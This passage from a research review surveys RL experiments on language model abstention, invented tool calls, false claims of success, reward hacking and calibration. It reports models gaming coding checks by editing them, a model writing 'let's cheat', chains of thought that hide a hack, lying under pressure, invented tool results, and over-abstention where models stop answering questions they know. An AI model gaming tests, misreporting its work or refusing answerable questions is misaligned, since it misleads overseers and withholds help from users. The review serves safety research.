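Adding unanswerable problems to training changes both the questions a model practices on and the responses that earn a reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the questions fixed and varied the reward. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark. One copy of each model received 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Another received 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right was above 50%.

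The table shows the results on CRAG's test questions when the models had to answer without retrieved documents. The abstention rates are calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| | right or wrong | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| | abstention scored separately | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
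| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | before training | 30.6% | 48.1% | 21.3% |
| | right or wrong | 35.3% | 64.5% | 0.2% |
| | abstention scored separately | 24.9% | 8.7% | 66.4% |

Under the right-or-wrong reward, Llama stopped abstaining. For every 100 questions, it attempted about 15 more than before training and got fewer than 3 more right and nearly 13 more wrong. This is direct evidence that such a reward can increase false statements about the world, at least when the training questions are factual.

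The copy whose reward scored abstention separately gave 41 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the copy trained with a right-or-wrong reward, and only 4 fewer correct ones. When it answered, it was wrong 30% of the time, compared with 57% for the other copy, so it was not abstaining at random. The two copies differed in their reward, so the reward caused the difference in their results.

Wei and colleagues also trained a copy of Llama by supervised learning on the correct answers, and it too stopped abstaining, so the loss of abstention is not specific to RL. This copy got 71% of the questions wrong, more than either RL copy. Imitating a definite answer to every question, including those the model can't answer from memory, apparently teaches the model to guess even without a reward.

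A right-or-wrong reward doesn't always raise the error rate either. When the questions came with retrieved documents, Llama's wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 39.5% under that reward, even though it almost stopped abstaining. Guessing also helped more on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Without documents, the copy of Llama trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered 16% of them correctly, twice as many as the other copy, but got the remaining 84% wrong.

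Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. With documents available, raising it from −0.5 to 0 and then to 0.5 increased Llama's abstention rate from 15% to 24% and then to 34%. Wrong answers fell from 27% to 19% and then to 16%, while correct answers fell from 58% to 57% and then to 51%.

In another variant, the team rewarded "I don't know" on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. Adding this to the right-or-wrong reward lowered wrong answers from 39.5% to 30.6%. Scoring abstention separately, without a list of such questions, lowered them to 19.4%. The list may have been less effective because it went out of date as the model learned.

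### Error penalties in math and logic

CRAG questions differ from the problems usually used in reasoning RL. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested a similar change on math problems and logic puzzles, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Setting λ to 0 gives the usual outcome reward.

On the harder problems of the MATH benchmark, Qwen3.5-4B trained without the penalty (λ = 0) got 11.4% wrong and almost never abstained. With λ = 1, it got 6.25% wrong and 87.6% right, the latter about one percentage point lower than without the penalty. With λ = 10, it got only 2.75% wrong but abstained on 34%. The researchers picked each run's best checkpoint by its score on these same problems, which makes every run look slightly better than it is.

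The puzzles were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Qwen3-1.7B trained without a penalty got about 15% of them wrong. With λ = 1, it got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5%, and the other 3% of its responses were wrong or malformed. It abstained much more often on the harder puzzles. This comparison is less well controlled than the one on CRAG because the run without a penalty used slightly different training settings and the deduction for malformed responses grew with λ.

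In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and IBM's Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as an extra option. They kept the reward for a wrong answer at −1 and varied the reward for abstaining. In the table, the threshold is the chance of being right above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The other columns give the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order.

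| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| before RL | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Both models abstained more often as the reward for abstaining increased. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, and the study did not include a copy of either model trained with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Jha and colleagues conclude that rewards between about −0.25 and 0.3 consistently reduce errors without severely harming accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Their results don't support this for the whole range, since Qwen made more errors at −0.25 than before RL and Granite answered no questions at 0.3.

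The same method failed to teach Granite to abstain on MATH. The model abstained on 0.03% of the problems before RL and on none after training with an abstention reward of −0.25, even though abstaining earned more than a wrong answer. The team attributes this to Granite using "I don't know" too rarely for RL to reinforce it. That explanation would also fit the failure of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on SUM.

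To get around this, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned Granite on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the correct answers. After RL with an abstention reward of −0.5, this version abstained on 39% of the MATH problems, but it solved only 35%, compared with 46% before any training and 66% after RL alone.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

OpenAI's proposal to state a confidence threshold with each question is only useful if models can adjust to the threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and still got more than 10% wrong.

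Training a model to adjust how often it abstains has also proved difficult. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on MATH with a penalty that varied from problem to problem and appeared in the prompt. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across models each trained with a single penalty. A model trained with a fixed penalty equal to the average did slightly better, which suggests that the adjustable model had mostly learned behavior suited to the average penalty.

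In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on math problems with a random threshold t in each prompt and OpenAI's matching penalty of t/(1−t) for a wrong answer. Wrong answers became less common during training, but the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. It abstained too much even under prompts with no penalty for errors, and in that case its accuracy was often lower than that of a copy trained with the ordinary reward.

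Wu and colleagues had more success when they removed abstention from the training. The model always answered and stated a confidence c, and the system withheld the answer afterward if c was below the user's threshold. A correct answer earned 2c − c² and a wrong one −c². With a threshold of 50%, the model either answered correctly or had a wrong answer withheld on 78% of the problems in BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard math problems, compared with 39% for a copy trained with the ordinary reward. With nothing withheld, the model's accuracy was 40%, against 36% for the ordinary copy, so the gain did not come from solving fewer problems.

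### When abstention takes over

Other models besides Granite also stopped answering. In Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle experiment, a penalty of 20 led to abstention on every puzzle. Bottman and Oblomkov saw almost the same result on grade-school math when "I don't know" earned too much relative to a correct answer. Such rewards probably cause abstention by making the expected reward for most answers lower than the reward for abstaining, but Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, found that a model can also stop answering questions that it almost always gets right.

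Their analysis uses the rewards 1, 0 and −λ. Let a be the probability that the model attempts a question, v the log-odds of attempting it, and q the chance that the attempt is right. In a basic policy-gradient method, the average change in v is proportional to

a(1 − a) × [q − (1 − q)λ − β(v − v₀)]

The first two terms in the brackets are the expected reward for answering. The last term comes from the penalty for drifting from the reference model, whose log-odds are v₀, and β sets the strength of that penalty. If each question had its own independent v and β were small, the model would learn to answer when the expected reward is positive and abstain when it is negative.

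A real model uses the same weights for all questions, so learning to abstain on hard questions can also lower v on easy ones. The reward for answering and the pull toward the reference model could both restore the easy answers, but both are multiplied by a(1 − a), so they weaken as a approaches zero. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value toward zero, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

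This can happen only if the model's accuracy is below the threshold, because only then does answering everything score worse on average than abstaining on everything. Jha and colleagues' results fit this condition. Without the option to abstain, Granite answered 47% of the medical questions correctly, below the two thresholds (50% and 65%) at which it came to abstain on most questions. Qwen answered 67.5% correctly, above every threshold in the table, and still answered most questions at every reward, including 58% of them at the highest.

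Che and colleagues tested the mechanism on trivia questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They mixed questions the model usually gets right with questions it usually gets wrong, in proportions that met the condition. The model had to begin its response with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for abstaining, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly. They then tracked 500 questions of the easier kind that were not in the training data.

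Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three seeds. The model was still right 94% to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control, they removed the reward-based updates from the hard questions and left the rest of the training unchanged, and the median stayed at 1.000 in all three seeds. Learning to abstain on the hard questions had therefore caused the model to abstain on the easy ones.

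The effect is not always permanent, so stopping a run early can miss the recovery. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model had almost stopped answering by step 10, answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps, and then began answering many of the questions again. In Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle run with a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles reached 97% around step 80 and fell back to about 10% by step 300.

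These experiments show that the failure can happen, but they don't measure how common it is. Che and colleagues built their training mixture to trigger it, and they did not test models that could phrase an abstention freely. When trained with a penalty of 1, TruthRL's models kept answering many questions. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL's training data probably did not meet the condition, for example because retrieved documents made the questions easier. The scores on CRAG make this plausible only if documents were available in training. The threshold was 50%, and before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right in 56% of its attempts with documents and 39% without them.

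### Separating the subject from the reward

Math content alone is not enough to cause the loss of abstention. If it were, replacing a tenth of the math problems or changing the reward should make little difference. But three of Shi and colleagues' models came to abstain on most unanswerable questions after the same math training with a tenth of the problems replaced. Mohamadi and colleagues' model made about a quarter as many errors on the same MATH problems when wrong answers carried a large penalty.

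Training on math might still reduce abstention more than training on trivia or instruction following with the same reward, perhaps because competition problems almost always have an answer. Testing this would require training copies of one model on different subjects with the same reward, then asking every copy the same factual questions, which none of these experiments did.

Jha and colleagues came closest, since they trained separate copies of Granite on medical questions and on math, with an abstention reward of −0.25. Abstention barely changed, going from 6.6% to 7.0% on the medical questions and from 0.03% to zero on math. But they tested each copy only on the subject it was trained on, so the results don't show how training on either subject affects answers on others.

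Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math with right-or-wrong rewards, and Wei and colleagues trained the same two models on factual questions with the same kind of reward. After math training, the models abstained on 0% to 9% of the questions in each unanswerable set. After factual training, they abstained on at most 0.2% of CRAG's questions without documents. The loss of abstention evidently doesn't require math training. The studies used different algorithms, prompts and test questions, so the figures can't show which subject reduces abstention more.

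Math training with a different reward can even reduce confident errors on factual questions. Wu and colleagues tested their confidence-trained model, which had trained only on math, on SimpleQA. It got about 6% of the questions right both before and after training. Its published scores imply that the share of questions it answered wrongly with at least 50% confidence fell from 80–86% to 40–46%.

The SimpleQA results don't show how much of the improvement came from the confidence reward, because they include no stated confidence from a model trained on the same math problems with the ordinary reward. They do include a model trained with the ordinary reward whose confidence the researchers took from PPO's value model. It answered only 3% of the questions correctly, half the starting model's rate. Ordinary math training may have reduced the model's factual accuracy, and the confidence reward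 may have prevented that loss. But this model did not have to state its confidence, so a difference in prompts could also have contributed.

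## Experiments on invented tool calls and false claims of success

After Shi and colleagues trained models on math, the models said "I don't know" less often, even on factual questions. Researchers can also look for such a spillover in tool calls, because they know exactly which tools a model had. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained one model with RL on tool tasks and another with RL on math alone, and reported more tool hallucination in both. Other groups have trained models on coding tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions, which raises the question of whether such models start to claim successes they haven't had.

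### Requests that no available tool can fulfill

Yin and colleagues took 349 tools from an existing set of agent safety tests and had ChatGPT-4o write requests for them. The tools covered areas such as web search, bank transfers and health care. Human reviewers removed requests that a model could partly answer from its own knowledge. This left 296 tools, with one request per tool for each of two tests.

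In the no-tool test, the user asks the model to use a named tool, but the model has no tools. In the wrong-tool test, the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the only tool available does something unrelated. In both tests, the model should say that it lacks the necessary tool. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, judges whether each response is a hallucination.

The judge's instructions define hallucination broadly. When a user asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to look up a restaurant's address with a tool it didn't have, the model claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". When a user asked a tool-trained model to transfer $500, it wrote a line of code and said the call would transfer the money, but didn't claim the transfer had gone through. Both responses count as hallucinations, so the published rates don't show how often a model invents a result.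 The researchers checked some of the judge's decisions by hand and agreed with the vast majority, but don't give an agreement rate.

The no-tool test also measures willingness to contradict the user, whose request implies that the tool exists. In the wrong-tool test, the instructions explain how to call functions but not what to do if none fits. Agents can face both conditions in real use, but a high score could reflect compliance as well as a false belief about tools.

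### RL on tool use and on math

In the first experiment, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ReCall, a published method that uses GRPO to teach a model to reason between tool calls. The training tasks came from SynTool, a synthetic dataset in which each task supplies a set of tools and a question the model can answer by combining them. A program runs the calls, and the reward depends on the outcome.

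The standard method makes the model write out its reasoning before it acts. The researchers also used the same data, reward function and settings to train a copy that called tools directly. In the table, the reward is the score on SynTool's validation tasks.

| Model | No-tool hallucination | Wrong-tool hallucination | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Tool RL without a reasoning step | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
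| Tool RL with a reasoning step | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The copy that reasoned first hallucinated on every wrong-tool request. The other copy's increase is much less certain. With 296 requests per test, sampling error alone could produce a gap of about 8 points between two models with rates near 40%, if their errors are independent. The 6.6-point rise on the no-tool test is within that range, and the 8.9-point rise on the wrong-tool test is barely outside it. Yin and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs with different seeds, so the variation between training runs is also unknown, though it is unlikely to explain the 55-point rise in the copy that reasoned first.

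Next, the team trained the same starting model with GRPO on GSM8K, grade-school math problems that involve no tools. As the model's math accuracy improved, its hallucination rate rose on both tests. This result is better evidence on whether math training changes unrelated behavior, because the model could not have learned to overuse tools from tasks that had none.

It is also the less fully reported of the two, since the paper shows the rise as a curve and doesn't state its size. The experiment used one model and one easy dataset, and without repeated runs it can't show whether a modest rise would appear again. It also had no control copy of the model trained for equally long on something other than reasoning problems. When asked for the same restaurant's address, the math-trained model claimed to have used the missing tool and gave another made-up address, much as the starting model had.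 The starting model already failed in this way on about a third of the no-tool requests, so at most RL made an existing failure more common.

### Testing the claim that reasoning is responsible

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with reasoning, rather than with RL in general. Their main evidence is the gap between the two tool-trained copies, which they describe as matched except for the reasoning step.

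Both copies had matched inputs, but the one that reasoned learned to use tools far more successfully, gaining 0.23 in reward while the other gained only 0.06. If hallucination grows with the amount a model learns about calling tools, the reasoning copy would hallucinate more even if reasoning had no effect of its own. The team saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, so it could compare the copies at the same reward. If a reasoning checkpoint with a reward near 0.28 hallucinated far more than 41.4% of the time, the evidence that reasoning itself increases hallucination would be much stronger.

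The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of reasoning during the test. A model might hallucinate more because RL changed its weights, or because a long chain of thought leads it to make a call it would otherwise have skipped. Models with a switchable reasoning mode isolate the second effect, since their weights stay the same. The table lists two of these models first, then other pairs that Yin and colleagues tested. Each arrow runs from the non-reasoning version to the reasoning version.

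| Models | Difference | No-tool hallucination | Wrong-tool hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning off or on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | reasoning off or on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruct or R1-distilled | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruct or R1-distilled | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Qwen3-4B (2507) | Instruct or Thinking | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
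| Qwen3-235B (2507) | Instruct or Thinking | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek | V3 or R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi-K2 | Instruct or Thinking | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

The reasoning version has the higher hallucination rate in all 16 comparisons, which is hard to attribute to chance, but some of the differences are tiny. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8B raised no-tool hallucinations from about 12 to 16 out of 296 responses. On the wrong-tool test, it raised the rate by 21 percentage points in Qwen3-8B but only 4 in Qwen3-32B. Reasoning at test time evidently increases some errors, but no increase in these two models comes close to the 55-point rise on the no-tool test after tool RL.

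In the pairs without a switch for turning reasoning on and off, the models also differ in other parts of their training, as they did in the comparisons of R1 and the distilled models on factual questions. Differences between model families are larger than most differences within a pair. Qwen3-8B with reasoning on hallucinated on 5.4% of no-tool requests and Kimi-K2-Thinking on 4.4%, compared with 34.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no reasoning mode. Other parts of a developer's training can keep the hallucination rate low even if reasoning raises it.

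*HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark without tool calls that checks models against a reference world with known facts, also found little effect of reasoning at test time. GPT-5.5's overall hallucination rate was 4.8% both with reasoning disabled and with a high reasoning budget. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at its maximum budget. The increase was concentrated in questions about causes, where its rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1%.

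Yin and colleagues ruled out one alternative explanation, that RL had simply made the model worse at following instructions. After tool RL with reasoning, scores on two instruction-following tests fell only slightly, from 62.4 to 59.8 and from 60.8 to 59.4. The score on a separate test of multi-turn tool calling rose from 13.6 to 23.5, so the model had become better at using the tools it had, even though it was also more likely to invoke tools it didn't have.

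### Changes inside the model

To look for a mechanism, Yin and colleagues compared the math-trained model's internal activations with those of the starting model using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of activations have the same structure and 0 when they have nothing in common. Similarity stayed above 0.9 in every layer on math problems, but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on requests from the tool tests. They call this drop a collapse of tool representations.

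The comparison includes only two kinds of input, the kind the model trained on and tool requests. It therefore can't show whether RL damaged the model's handling of tool requests in particular or changed its handling of unfamiliar inputs in general. Distinguishing these explanations would require a third set of inputs, such as poems or history questions. A similar drop on those would mean that the change was general.

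A further analysis in the same paper makes tool-specific damage less likely. In the model trained on SynTool, similarity in the first few layers fell to about 0.86–0.88 on both tool tasks and math problems. This model hallucinated on 90% of no-tool requests, yet its activations on tool inputs changed less than those of the math-trained model. The tool inputs in the two analyses came from different datasets, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, the size of the change in activations isn't a good guide to how often a model invents tools.

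The team also trained simple classifiers to tell correct responses from hallucinated ones by their activations. The best signals came from late layers of the residual stream, the running sum that carries information from layer to layer. Accuracy there was more than 14 points above the 50% expected from guessing. An accuracy of around 65% is still a weak signal, and the layers where the two kinds of response differ may not be where the error starts.

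### Two repairs and their cost

Yin and colleagues tried two ways to reduce hallucination in the tool-trained model. One, an instruction not to use tools that weren't provided, lowered the no-tool hallucination rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%.

The other repair was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trained the model to prefer admitting that a tool was missing over inventing a call, and to prefer using an available tool over needlessly declining. No-tool hallucination fell to 55.8% and wrong-tool hallucination to 71.4%, but the reward on SynTool also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.

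DPO therefore undid a little over 60% of the increase in hallucination on each test and about half of the gain in reward. The repaired model still used tools better than the starting model but also hallucinated more. The paper's abstract says that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility", but two attempts on one model are far too little evidence for that claim. According to the limitations section, the team didn't try changing the reward. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) repeats the claim, describing a trade-off with no known resolution, although it also interprets the finding as a failure to abstain, which suggests an obvious repair.

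Tool-focused RL does not necessarily make invented tool calls more common. *ToolRLA* (2026) reports that they fell from about 8% after supervised fine-tuning to under 1% after GRPO. Its developers listed every valid tool in the prompt and had the system return an error with the correct names whenever the model called an unknown tool. About 5% of the supervised examples also showed a model recovering from such an error. The developers report the combined effect of these measures and training, so the result doesn't show what GRPO did alone. The test is also easier than Yin and colleagues', in which no suitable tool exists.

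### When tests reward wrong programs

In coding tasks, a wrong program still earns the full reward if it passes the available tests, and this faulty reward can teach a model something its developers did not intend. The model may have made a mistake that the tests miss, or it may have exploited the tests, which is called reward hacking. In either case, the model makes a false report of success only if it tells someone that the task is done.

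Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the innocent kind in an experiment that preregistered its main comparisons and criteria. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO on the same 250 short Python tasks. One copy was rewarded using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using a stricter set averaging 105 per task. Zhang repeated the comparison with five seeds, then ran the same design on two other small models.

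The weak tests rewarded many wrong programs. The copy trained with them received a training reward about 8 points higher than the copy trained with the stricter tests. In the Qwen runs, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the stricter tests. Zhang examined all of them and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Most of the others had failed because of defects in the stricter tests or unclear requirements. In 12% of the GRPO groups where at least one program passed the weak tests, every program that passed them failed the stricter tests, so those programs received all the positive advantage.

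Even so, the copies performed almost equally well. On new tasks scored with the stricter tests, the copy trained on weak tests was only 0.2 percentage points behind, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests stayed near 15% throughout training. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, so Zhang concludes that the weak tests failed to correct existing errors and did not teach new ones. The share also did not grow in longer runs of 800 steps on the two other models, though a moderate rise in one of them could have gone undetected.

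*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a compatible result for a 9-billion-parameter model that fixes bugs in real software. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrongly accepted fixes lowered the training reward by 13 points. Applying the new tests to fixes from a model trained without them lowered that model's reward by about as much, which suggests that the reward fell mostly because the scoring was stricter.

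In these experiments, rewarding some wrong answers did not noticeably make small models produce more of them, which weakens one explanation for false claims of success. But the models had no easy way to tamper with the tests, and the researchers scored the models' programs but not their claims about those programs.

### When models learn to game the tests

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives models an arithmetic puzzle in a small program. The model can edit both the program and the code that checks its answer, so it can either solve the puzzle or change the files to make the check pass. The reward depends only on the check. A separate calculation, not used in training, shows whether the model solved the original puzzle.

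Under RL alone, two of eight models learned to cheat, and the others got better at the puzzle. The team next tried fine-tuning models before RL on about 15,600 solutions by o4-mini. These were all the solutions that passed the check, and about 1.2% of them cheated. Several models that had not learned to cheat under RL alone now did so during RL, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which cheated on 96% of problems in the final test. Llama-3.1-8B still did not learn to cheat.

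The same gameable reward had very different effects depending on what the models had learned beforehand. In a follow-up test that held the fine-tuning data at 2,000 examples and varied only the share that cheated, higher shares generally led to earlier cheating. This matters for comparisons involving distilled models, because a teacher's dishonest shortcuts can pass a filter that checks only outcomes and then spread during the student's RL training.

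Gaming can also extend beyond the training tasks. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of gameable coding tasks, and both models then gamed held-out tasks with a different structure. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its chain of thought.

### From gaming tests to false reports

Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, makes the strongest claim about the consequences of reward hacking. It concerns coding environments from the company's own training, and according to Zhang's summary, it shows that a model that learns to hack can become broadly misaligned. Broad misalignment covers many kinds of bad behavior, so a higher overall rate of misalignment doesn't show that the model made more false reports about its work.

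*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a follow-up from the UK AI Security Institute, looked for the same effect outside Anthropic's training environments. In some runs trained with an added penalty, the model gamed the tests while its chain of thought described a real attempt to solve the problem, which comes close to a false report of success. But there was more misalignment in the runs without the penalty, where the model reasoned about the hack. Dishonesty about the work and broad misalignment moved in opposite directions, so neither can be used as a measure of the other.

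Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) come closest to the needed comparison in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-20b on some of Yudelson and Ivanov's gameable tasks. One was the released model. The other two had first learned written rules, which included being honest and never gaming an evaluation, and differed mainly in the reason given for the rules.

Training raised the released model's rate of gaming from 3% to 38% on held-out coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, and the versions with rules also learned to game. Khursheed and colleagues measured lying with factual questions from MASK, a test that pressures a model to tell someone something it believes is false. Lying rose in only one of the three models, a version that had learned the rules.

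RL on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, which nobody had deliberately made gameable, also increased lying, so the gameable reward may not have been the cause. Earlier in the same study, supervised training on the rules had lowered the rate of lying, but the rate returned close to its original level after RL that rewarded the model for following those rules. Further RL may weaken recently learned honesty even when the reward doesn't favor dishonesty. However, the researchers taught each set of rules only once, and the effect appeared in few models.

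MASK also measures lying under pressure about a known fact, which differs from volunteering that a program works when it doesn't. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) measures the latter more directly. Its agents work on small Python tasks in which one of five tests contradicts the instructions, and the study records whether the final report mentions the conflict and whether it claims that all tests passed. The study compares models under different conditions, not before and after training. Running the same tasks on Khursheed and colleagues' models at each stage would show whether gameable rewards make false reports more common.

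Researchers have also looked for dishonesty in a model's activations. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn to write known test answers into their code. According to Zhang, it tracks these models with probes meant to detect deception and measures how far their internal representations drift. Zhang points out that a rising probe score doesn't show that RL created a tendency to deceive, because RL could have selected one that was already there. Linking a probe score to a false report would also require checking what the model told the user.

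### Three explanations

RL could lead to invented tool calls and false claims of success by teaching the model to always act, rewarding claims that nobody checks, or damaging its knowledge of tools. These explanations predict different results, and existing experiments support some more than others.

The explanation that training instills a habit of always acting fits the tool-trained model best. Every SynTool task supplies the tools needed to solve it, so the model never earned a reward for saying that a tool was missing. We would expect a model trained this way to call some tool on every wrong-tool request, and it did. This explanation fits the GSM8K result less well because those problems contain no tools. To account for that result, training would have to instill a more general habit of always producing an answer, like the one behind the "hallucination tax" in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

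The explanation with the most direct experimental support is that training rewards unsupported claims, but that support comes from other tasks. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded a model for verdicts that no checker had confirmed, it learned to bluff if the reward was high enough. In SynTool, by contrast, a program runs the calls, and an invented result will rarely lead to the correct answer. Unchecked claims are more likely to be rewarded when a grader reads the model's own account of its work, as some commentators suspect happened with the laptop o3 invented. None of the coding experiments described here rewarded models for such accounts.

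The explanation that training damages the model's knowledge of its tools has the weakest support. In the wrong-tool test, the prompt lists the one available tool, so the model doesn't need to remember which tools exist. After tool RL, the model was better at calling the tools it had. In Bottman and Oblomkov's collapsed models, a probe could still separate true verdicts from false ones, so a model can retain a distinction it no longer acts on. A simple test would be to ask the tool-trained model, before giving it the request, which tools it has and whether any of them can do the job. If it answers correctly and then invents a call anyway, its knowledge of the tools is intact.

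Researchers could test the habit explanation by removing the necessary tool from a tenth of the SynTool tasks and rewarding the model for reporting that it is missing, much as Shi and colleagues did with unanswerable math problems. If a habit of always acting causes the hallucination, this training should reduce it without much loss of skill on the other tasks. OpenAI's training of GPT-5 with broken tools gives some reason to expect this, though the improvement was largest on tests that resembled the training.

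## Evidence on calibration

Inflated confidence can mislead a user much as a false report of success can. Training with an outcome reward can make a model more certain of its wrong answers as well as its right ones, but that doesn't always raise its expected calibration error (ECE). In experiments by three research groups, ECE mostly fell on problems like those in the training data, largely because accuracy rose. Results outside the training domain conflict and depend on how the researchers measured confidence.

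### Stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by using the confidence stated in its response, computing it from the token probabilities of the whole response or the answer alone, or sampling several responses to the same question and taking the share that match. Users normally see only the stated confidence.

Two of these measures can give quite different results for the same model. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a right-or-wrong reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They scored its confidence by AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. The model's stated confidence scored 0.50, no better than chance, while the average probability of its answer tokens scored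 0.72. The model therefore had some information about which answers were wrong that its stated confidence did not convey.

The token probabilities were still far too high, with an ECE of 0.36, compared with 0.37 for stated confidence. Damani and colleagues explain that the model typically settles on an answer while reasoning, so it is nearly certain of the answer's tokens when it writes them. Probabilities over a whole response have another weakness because they measure how predictable the text was to the model, and a wrong solution can consist of very predictable steps.

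There is less evidence on agreement between repeated answers. RL makes rewarded answers more likely, so repeated samples should become more alike. Puri and colleagues say that post-training often collapses a model's answers onto a single dominant one. They drew three answers per question from a Qwen3-8B model trained with an ordinary reward, using HotpotQA questions with key paragraphs missing. On average, only 59% of the answers in a set were distinct, although fewer than a fifth were correct. Their main results don't include the same test on the model before RL, so they don't show how much of the repetition came from RL.

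### Rising confidence in a GRPO run on Qwen3-8B

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, on the DeepScaleR math problems. The reward depended only on correctness. During training, average token-based confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The model ended up almost equally confident in everything it wrote, although more than half of its answers on the 2024 AIME were still wrong.

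To measure overconfidence, the team used positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the confidence bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, token-based PCE rose from 0.431 to 0.505 while accuracy rose from 27.5% to 42.5%. The table gives averages over five math benchmarks, with each arrow running from the model before RL to the model after it. (The paper's text presents the average PCE figures as if they were for the AIME.)

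| Kind of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Stated | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.426 → 0.363 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

The same training run raised PCE for token probabilities and lowered it for stated confidence. ECE fell for both, presumably because accuracy rose more than confidence. The clearest sign of harm is the drop in AUROC, which means that stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones after training.

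ECE also fell in nine of ten comparisons on two other models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. Ma and colleagues point out that ECE can improve simply because a model gets more answers right, so they added PCE.

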